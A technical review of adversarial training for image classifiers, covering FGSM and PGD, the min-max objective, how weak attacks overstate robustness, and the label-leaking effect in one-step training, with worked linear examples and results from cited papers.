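# Single-step and multi-step adversarial training, and the label-leaking problem

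## Adversarial examples and the min-max training objective

Adversarial training aims to make a neural network harder to fool by altering each training input slightly to increase the network's error, then training the network on the altered input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where it is easy to state how large a change an attacker may make. The alteration can come from a single gradient computation or from a sequence of them, which takes more computation but usually increases the error more. Networks trained on one-step alterations can score well against one-step attacks and still have almost no resistance to stronger ones.

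### Classifiers and their two gradients

An image classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers with one for each colour channel of each pixel, and outputs a probability for every possible label. The network's weights, written $\theta$, determine these probabilities. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is 0.01 when $p_y = 0.99$ and rises to 4.6 when $p_y = 0.01$.

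Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The training algorithm moves the weights in the opposite direction. But the loss also depends on the input, and the same backward pass can produce $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Ordinary training doesn't use this second gradient, but an attacker uses it to change the image in a direction that raises the loss. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* describes this procedure for a trained network, whose parameters stay constant. The equivalent PyTorch tutorial gives the example of a panda photograph that the network labels a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel value, although the image still plainly shows a panda.

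Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the change $r$ of smallest Euclidean length such that the network labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They could only approximate this smallest change, but for every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

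Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51% even though the images were hardly readable. Adversarial changes also carried over between networks. When Szegedy and colleagues computed examples for a small digit classifier, a network of a different size misclassified 20.3% of them. It misclassified none of the images with random noise of greater magnitude.

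They also tried to fix the problem by mixing newly generated adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit network, and its error on ordinary test digits fell. But each example required its own constrained optimisation, which made the approach impractical at the time, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claimed defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. In the threat model that dominates this literature, the attacker wants any wrong label at all and may change every coordinate of the input by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget:

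$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every coordinate } i.$$

This region is an $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x$. Szegedy and colleagues had asked how small a successful change could be, whereas here the maximum size is fixed in advance and the question is whether any change within it succeeds.

The most common budget for colour images is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and 8/255 means eight of those steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the altered image must still be valid. The change to any one pixel is small, but all the values can change at once, each in its own direction. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of permitted images can have as many as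 3,780 digits.

Real attackers don't have to stay within such a box. They can rotate a picture or paste something over part of it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to support careful work and because a network that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered input on another network and feeds it to the target, relying on the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

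A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the attack and its budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers a template for a complete claim, which states the accuracy, a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255) and that the attacker has full white-box access.

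Four datasets recur throughout this report. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Because the digits are nearly black and white, researchers often allow a budget as large as 0.3. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, and CIFAR-100 contains images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in a thousand classes, and researchers commonly use a budget of 4/255 for it.

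CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255 is the standard benchmark, and it remains difficult. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 98 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. *Position* (2025), a critical essay on the field, calls robustness to small bounded changes a toy problem that is still largely unsolved.

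### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled inputs. For one input and fixed weights, the inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss at those worst points. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of problem to Abraham Wald's work in statistics around 1940. It gave them a common description of attack and defence, and a target that does not depend on any particular attack.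 If the inner maximum is close to zero for an input, no allowed change to that input can fool the network, even one found by a method not yet invented.

In practice, training alternates between two steps. For each small batch of images, the algorithm first holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging $\delta$ for each image. It then holds those changes fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the altered images, and takes an ordinary training step. The worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies treating it as a constant in the second step if the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, but the theorem gives no guarantee when the search returns a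 poor $\delta$.

### Why nobody solves the inner problem exactly

The loss of a deep network, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, so gradient ascent can stop at one that is not the highest. The search can be hard for other algorithms too. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) considers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. It proves that deciding whether such a network has any adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known. Finding weights that make the network robust, even at a single input, belongs to a class of problems conjectured to be harder still, because the weights must withstand every allowed change, while an attacker needs to find only one that works. These are worst-case results, proved using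 networks constructed to encode logical formulas, so they don't establish how hard these problems usually are for networks trained in practice.

An exact answer is sometimes possible for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, treated each ReLU as a binary variable in an otherwise linear problem and used a solver to find the answer. This is feasible because most units cannot switch between on and off anywhere inside the perturbation budget. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 remained undecided per image, and the solver needed about 3.5 seconds for each image. Checking the full test set took around ten hours on eight processors. At that speed, a single pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take more than two days, and training requires many passes. A second network with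 the same architecture but different training took nearly forty times as long per image.

Training therefore uses an approximation. Of the widely used methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation. It computes one gradient and moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed region after each one, and PGD-20 takes twenty steps.

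### Every attack gives an upper bound

If an attack finds a misclassified input within the perturbation budget, the network is not robust at the original input. But the search is approximate, so it can miss such inputs even when they exist. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack can overestimate it by more.

One network from Mądry and colleagues shows how wide the range can be. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with PGD and attacked it in several ways, always with a budget of 8/255:

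| Attack | Network used to compute it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD-7 | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
| PGD-7 | An independently trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | The target itself | 45.8% |

The weights are the same in every row, but the second row alone would make the network seem almost immune. Transfer attacks are especially likely to overstate robustness in this way, because their success depends on how closely the attacked network resembles the one used to create the adversarial examples. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

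Tjeng and colleagues could compute true robust accuracy, so they could also measure how much PGD missed. For an MNIST network with a budget of 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images, close to the true figure of 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained and tested with a budget of 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.78% and true robust accuracy was 51.02%, so PGD overstated robustness by almost ten percentage points.

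Published defences have often turned out much weaker than first reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. They ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and one MNIST model from 64.25% to zero. The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Much of the overestimation came from careless testing. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modified defended networks so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example,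 then reran the original attacks. For 11 of 13 defences, the attacks used in the published evaluation failed this test.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label, so it cannot exceed accuracy under attack. True robust accuracy lies between the two, which are occasionally close. Croce and Hein list an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, certified defences in 2020 were not yet competitive with adversarial training.

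The same inequality applies during training. The loss at whatever $\delta$ the attack returns is at most the true maximum, so adversarial training pushes down a lower bound on the quantity it is supposed to minimise. That bound can fall because the worst case has improved or because the attack has become worse at finding it. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true maximum and the loss the attack finds the model's obscurity to that attack. A tester who suspects such a gap can run a stronger attack afterwards, but training uses only the loss at the points its own attack supplies, and it adjusts the weights on which that attack's success depends. An exact search would remove the danger but is infeasible, and every additional gradient step makes training slower, so the practical question is how accurately training has to solve the inner problem.

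## The fast gradient sign method and training on its examples

Replacing the loss with a linear approximation makes the inner maximisation easy, and computing that approximation takes only one gradient. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the resulting attack, FGSM, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and trained a network on the examples it produced.

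### Deriving the step

Hold the weights fixed and let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient at the original input. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Each coordinate has its own limit and contributes its own term, which means the attacker can choose the coordinates one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Where $g_i$ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and by convention the pixel stays as it is. Together these choices give

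$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The approximate loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, uses Hölder's inequality to prove that no allowed change can increase a linear function more.

Suppose the loss has gradients of 2, −0.1 and 0.003 with respect to three pixel values. FGSM moves them by $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. It changes the third pixel as much as the first, although its effect on the loss is hundreds of times smaller, because the limit of $\epsilon$ applies to each pixel separately. If the limit were on the Euclidean length of the whole change, moving one pixel further would leave less room to move the others. The best step would then be proportional to the gradient, and the third pixel would hardly move. Implementations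 also clip any value that leaves the valid pixel range, as described in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training.

### How small changes add up

Consider a classifier that separates ships from frogs with a weighted sum of pixel values, $s = w \cdot x + b$. A positive score means a ship, and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. Let the image have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and let every weight be either 0.05 or −0.05. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight and raises every one that has a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0016, but the total is

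$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8.$$

The attack lowers an image's score from 2 to −2.8, which reduces the classifier's probability for "ship" from 88% to 6%. If the attacker had chosen each sign at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.09.

In general, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The total effect can therefore grow with the size of the image even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the score would move 49 times as far if $m$ were the same.

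Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. Designers build networks from units that behave almost linearly, such as ReLUs, because these make training easier. If networks are close to linear, an attack derived for linear models should work on them. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM fooled a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on 89.4% of test digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

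The argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same data, a perturbation that increases one network's error should increase the others' too, and the networks should make similar mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed examples on the maxout network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A classifier built from strongly nonlinear units agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases.

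### When one step is exact

FGSM finds the true inner maximum if no coordinate of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the allowed box, even if the gradient's size varies. The ship-and-frog classifier meets this condition. Its loss is curved, so the gradient changes in size, but raising a given pixel value always moves the loss in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore compute the exact worst case for a classifier of this kind that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At a budget of 0.25, the classifier's error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

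Deep networks have no such guarantee. A ReLU network is linear only as long as no unit switches on or off, and its gradient jumps when one does. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method for finding every such jump along a straight line between two inputs, and applied it to lines from images to their misclassified FGSM versions. These lines crossed many linear pieces, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. If the linear explanation held strictly, both ends of each line would lie on the same piece. The gradients along the lines differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average.

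Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. Their measurements are strong evidence against that explanation as a full account of deep networks, although linearity is still enough to produce adversarial examples in linear models. The measurements don't show that FGSM fails, since every line they examined ended at an image that had fooled the network. The step raises the loss if enough of the signs are right, but without linearity there is no assurance that a point with much higher loss isn't nearby.

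The problem appears at larger budgets. Against a linear model, a bigger step always does more damage. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, but accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32/255. It approached zero only at budgets so large that people could no longer recognise the images. Attacks that recomputed the gradient after every small step caused more errors with much finer changes.

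*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), strongly discourage using it for attack or defence, because the gradient at one point is often a poor predictor of the loss elsewhere in the box of allowed perturbations.

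### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered input:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives equal weight to the losses on clean and adversarial examples, and computed new adversarial examples at every training step. The sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its derivative gives the training algorithm no information about how a change in the weights would change the attack.

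For a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, this approach solves the inner problem exactly. The attack reduces the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the loss on the altered input is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b))\big).$$

Training therefore favours small weights, but this effect weakens once the margin is large enough to withstand the attack. A conventional penalty on the sum of the weights does not weaken. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied such a penalty to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and training error stayed above 5%. For a deep network, the corresponding penalty is only approximate. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives it as $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, which depends only on the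 gradient at the original input.

On MNIST, training on the mixed loss reduced a maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation digits to decide when to stop training. Over five runs, the average error on ordinary digits was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for a network of that size without adversarial training. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, while a normally trained network misclassified 89.4%. Its average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

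Training with random noise gave no comparable benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with every pixel shifted at random by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and its error on FGSM examples was 86.2%. Another, trained with noise drawn uniformly from the range between those values, had an error of 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the ship-and-frog example, so they rarely give the network a harder image to learn from.

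The 17.9% figure is only a lower bound on the worst-case error at that budget, and another result suggests that the true figure was higher. FGSM examples computed on the original network caused 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples computed with the trained network's own gradients. An attacker with the target's gradients should do better than one without them. The difference is only about 170 of the 10,000 test digits, but it means that FGSM did not find the most harmful points when it used the network's own gradients.

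Researchers still use one-step training because it needs only about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies it to world models, which are networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. The paper starts each attack from a random point in the box and reports no consistent benefit from two or three steps of PGD.

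### Choosing a different label

FGSM uses the true label because it raises the loss for that label. Other one-step attacks use the same amount of computation but choose the label differently. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared several of them. The simplest replaces the true label with the one the network currently predicts, which produces exactly the same change as FGSM whenever the network is right. Targeted attacks instead pick a wrong label $t$ and make it more probable, by lowering the loss for that label:

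$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)).$$

The target can be a random class ("step rnd.") or the class the network gives the lowest probability ("step l.l."). Kurakin and colleagues had already used the least likely class in their physical-world experiments. ImageNet has many similar categories, so an attack that only raises the loss may just turn one breed of sled dog into another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might turn a dog into an aeroplane.

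To compare the variants as training methods, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with each and then attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255:

| Images used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Random target | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Least likely target | 76.3% | 76.2% |
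| Random signs | 76.5% | 35.0% |

Training on adversarial examples made with the true label gave more than ten points higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, a sign of label leaking rather than robustness. Kurakin and colleagues recommended the two targeted methods, which did well both on clean images and under attack, and used step l.l. for their main experiments.

### One-step training on ImageNet

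Earlier adversarial training had used small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time. After 10,000 steps on clean images alone, they began replacing 16 of every 32 images with step l.l. versions, computed on the current network. Each altered image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the loss, so altered images made up about 23% of the total weight. Training lasted around 150,000 steps.

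Kurakin and colleagues found that each batch had to contain both clean and altered images for training to succeed at this scale. The mix mattered because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. They also found that a network trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they drew $\epsilon$ separately for each image from a bell-shaped distribution between 0 and 16/255, in which small values were the most common.

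Altering only 4 images in each batch of 32 raised accuracy under step l.l. at 8/255 from 27.8% to 69.4% without lowering clean accuracy. Altering 16 raised accuracy under the attack to 76.1%. Altering all 32 brought no further gain and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points.

The main results, again at a budget of 8/255, depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Step l.l. training |
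|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step l.l. | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative l.l. | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The basic iterative attack repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does, and the iterative least-likely attack does the same with step l.l. Each takes ten steps of 1/255 at this budget. Kurakin and colleagues ran these two attacks slightly earlier in training, when the clean accuracies were 78.3% and 77.4%.

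The step l.l. attack lowered the trained network's accuracy by only three points. The iterative least-likely attack, with the same budget and the same kind of target, left only 3.0% of images correctly classified. So for roughly 71% of test images, a damaging change existed within the same box but the single step failed to find it. Training had greatly reduced the loss at the points that step l.l. reached while leaving the true inner maximum high. A deeper version of the network scored slightly better against step l.l., but Kurakin and colleagues found no model size at which accuracy under iterative attack came close to clean accuracy.

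*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes the weakness of FGSM-trained networks to a single step's failure to find effective attack points, but that can't be the whole explanation here. The same step had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 51 points, so it was effective until training made it ineffective. Either the network had learned to classify the particular points that the step reached, or its gradients had changed so that the step reached less harmful ones. Accuracy figures alone don't show which happened.

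Kurakin and colleagues partly defended one-step training on the grounds that iterative examples transferred poorly between networks, which makes them less useful to an attacker without access to the target network. At a budget of 16/255, between 9% and 15% of successful iterative least-likely examples also fooled another network, compared with 47% to 59% for FGSM. However, the networks in this comparison had all received ordinary training, and the argument does not apply to white-box attacks.

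Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, produced no robustness and substantially reduced clean accuracy, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Later work succeeded with multi-step training on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four classifiers trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 images, their accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit is between 42.2% and 62.3%, compared with 7.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' network under its strongest iterative attack. Such robustness has usually reduced clean accuracy by far more than the 0.8 points lost with step l.l. training. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of 30 robust ImageNet models was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary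 models with the same architecture.

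## Label leaking: how a one-step attack gives away the answer

A network trained on FGSM examples can classify attacked images more accurately than the originals. An attack is supposed to make images harder to classify, so the altered images must contain useful information that the originals lack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and Kurakin and colleagues concluded that this change carries information about the label, which the network can learn to use. They called this effect label leaking.

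### Definition and measurements

Under their definition, an image's label has leaked if and only if the network correctly classifies the altered image when the attack used the true label but misclassifies a corresponding altered image when the attack did not. Because the definition compares two altered images, labels can leak even when accuracy under attack is lower than clean accuracy. The definition doesn't specify which label-free attack to use. An image could also qualify just because the label-free attack found a more harmful alteration, so counting leaked labels only roughly measures how much a network depends on them.

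Kurakin and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, one with FGSM and one with step l.l., the one-step attack that targets the least likely class. They then tested each network with its own training attack:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step l.l. | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

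With FGSM, accuracy on images attacked at 8/255 was 12.1 percentage points higher than on clean images. The test set had 50,000 images, so the network got at least 6,000 of them wrong in their original form but right after the attack. These account for more than half of its mistakes on clean images. The step l.l. network was not more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

Accuracy under FGSM also rose as the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. When measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing allowed changes that would cause the model to misclassify inputs.

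Kurakin and colleagues also tested the MNIST network that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had trained on FGSM examples, and found that it leaked labels too. At most, 79 of the 10,000 test labels leaked, at a budget of 0.3. At the similar budget of 0.25, the network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, so a gain of less than one percentage point was easy to miss. The network's error rate was higher on attacked digits than on clean ones at all seven budgets that Kurakin and colleagues list, from 0.05 to 0.5.

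### A worked example

The classifier that separates ships from frogs with a weighted sum of pixel values shows where the label goes. Let $y = +1$ for a ship and $y = -1$ for a frog, and let the score be $s = w \cdot x + b$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{y}{1 + e^{ys}}\, w.$$

The denominator is always positive, so it has no effect on the signs. FGSM therefore makes the change

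$$\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w).$$

The pattern $p = \mathrm{sign}(w)$ is the same for every image. FGSM subtracts $\epsilon p$ from every ship and adds it to every frog, whatever the picture looks like. To measure how strongly the pattern is present, multiply each pixel's change by the corresponding entry of $p$ and add up the results. For 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, this gives

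$$p \cdot \delta = -y \times 3072 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx -96\,y.$$

Unaltered images also differ in how much of the pattern they contain, but by much less. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the pattern is unrelated to the structure of the images, $p \cdot x$ has a standard deviation of about $0.25 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 14$. The attack shifts $p \cdot x$ by almost seven standard deviations. Comparing a single weighted sum to a threshold would recover the label almost every time, even though the attack changes no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range.

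The linear classifier can't use this. Its score on the altered image is $s - \epsilon y \|w\|_1$, which is always worse for the true label than $s$. To benefit, it would have to give a ship a higher score when $p \cdot x$ falls, which means reversing the signs of its weights. But the attack uses the current weights, so the pattern would reverse too. A linear score has the same slope at the original image, where the attack computes its gradient, and at the altered image, where the classifier makes its prediction.

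A nonlinear network can have different slopes at the two points. Let $r$ be $p \cdot x$ minus its average over clean images, and consider the score

$$F(x) = c(x) + f(r), \qquad f(r) = 0.05\,r - 0.2\max(0,\, r - 48) + 0.2\max(0,\, -r - 48).$$

$c(x)$ comes from the shapes and colours in the picture, and for simplicity we treat it as constant within the perturbation budget. The function $f$ needs only two ReLUs. It has the same slope as the linear classifier between $-48$ and $48$, and its slope reverses outside that range. Almost all clean images lie within the range, so FGSM makes the same change to them as before.

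For example, an image of a ship starts with $c = 2$ and $r = 0$. Halfway through the FGSM step, $r$ has fallen to $-48$ and the score to $-0.4$, so the network labels the image a frog. At the end of the step, $r$ is $-96$, $f$ is $+4.8$ and the score is 6.8, so the network labels the image a ship with near certainty.

Next take a frog with $c = 1$ and $r = 0$, which the network wrongly labels a ship. FGSM with the true label raises $r$ to 96, where $f$ is $-4.8$. The score becomes $-3.8$, and the network now correctly labels the image a frog. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy in this way because the attack takes its direction from the correct label, even on images the network misclassified. If the attacker uses the predicted label instead, $r$ falls to $-96$, the score becomes 5.8 and the network still labels the image a ship. This difference between the two attacks meets Kurakin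 and colleagues' definition of a leaked label.

One-step training rewards this arrangement. If the network ignored the pattern, the ship's score would be 2 everywhere within the budget, with a loss of 0.13. With $f$, the loss after the FGSM step is only 0.001. But adding $\epsilon p$ to the ship, as FGSM does to frogs, is also within the budget, and it lowers the ship's score to $-2.8$ and raises its loss to 2.9. FGSM doesn't find this change because the slope at the original image points the other way.

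### Evidence from trained networks

The example shows that such a network can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces one. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether it does. They trained networks on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 until resistance to multi-step attacks had collapsed. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM change for that label and checked whether the network output that label for the changed image. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and an attack that worked as intended would push the rate below that, since FGSM is meant to make the chosen label less likely. A network trained with a budget of 16/255 output the random label more than 90% of the time, so it was mostly classifying the perturbation instead of the picture.

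With a budget of 8/255, the rate reached only about 40%, although such a network classified 99.3% of FGSM examples correctly when the attack used the true labels. The difference suggests that the smaller perturbation doesn't always override the picture. When the attack uses the true label, the perturbation and the picture both point to that label.

He and colleagues also took a single test image, made one FGSM change for each of the ten classes and gradually increased the size of each change. Small changes fooled the network, but as their size approached the full budget, the network began to output whichever label the attack had used. The ship in the worked example shows the same reversal.

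Part of the network seems to specialise in this task. In a network trained at 8/255, He and colleagues removed the first-layer channel whose output varied most, out of 64. Accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Removing the corresponding channel from a network that still resisted multi-step attacks lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

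Unlike in the example, the perturbations in real networks have no single fixed pattern. The gradient of a deep network depends on the image, and with ten classes it combines the gradients of ten scores. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for a component that perturbations of the same class share. During one-step training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, they penalized perturbations that resembled the running average for their class. The final network's accuracy under PGD-10 was 34.0%, compared with zero without the penalty. They took this as confirmation that a shared component exists.

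However, the shared component may be small. Zhao and colleagues found that in one of the two training methods they studied, it made up only a marginal part of the perturbations after the collapse. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. So the label signal probably varies with the image more than the worked example suggests. But *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that the signal from some images can transfer to others, so it isn't entirely specific to each image.

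The signal depends on the network's current weights. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) saved copies of a network throughout FGSM training and used each copy to generate adversarial examples against the finished network. The finished network did well on examples from late copies but poorly on those from early copies.

### Choosing the label for training

The obvious remedy for label leaking is to train with an attack that doesn't use the true label. When Kurakin and colleagues compared training attacks, networks trained with random or least likely target classes were almost as accurate under FGSM at 8/255 as on clean images. Training with another label-free attack, which makes the network's prediction as uncertain as possible, reached only 59.5%.

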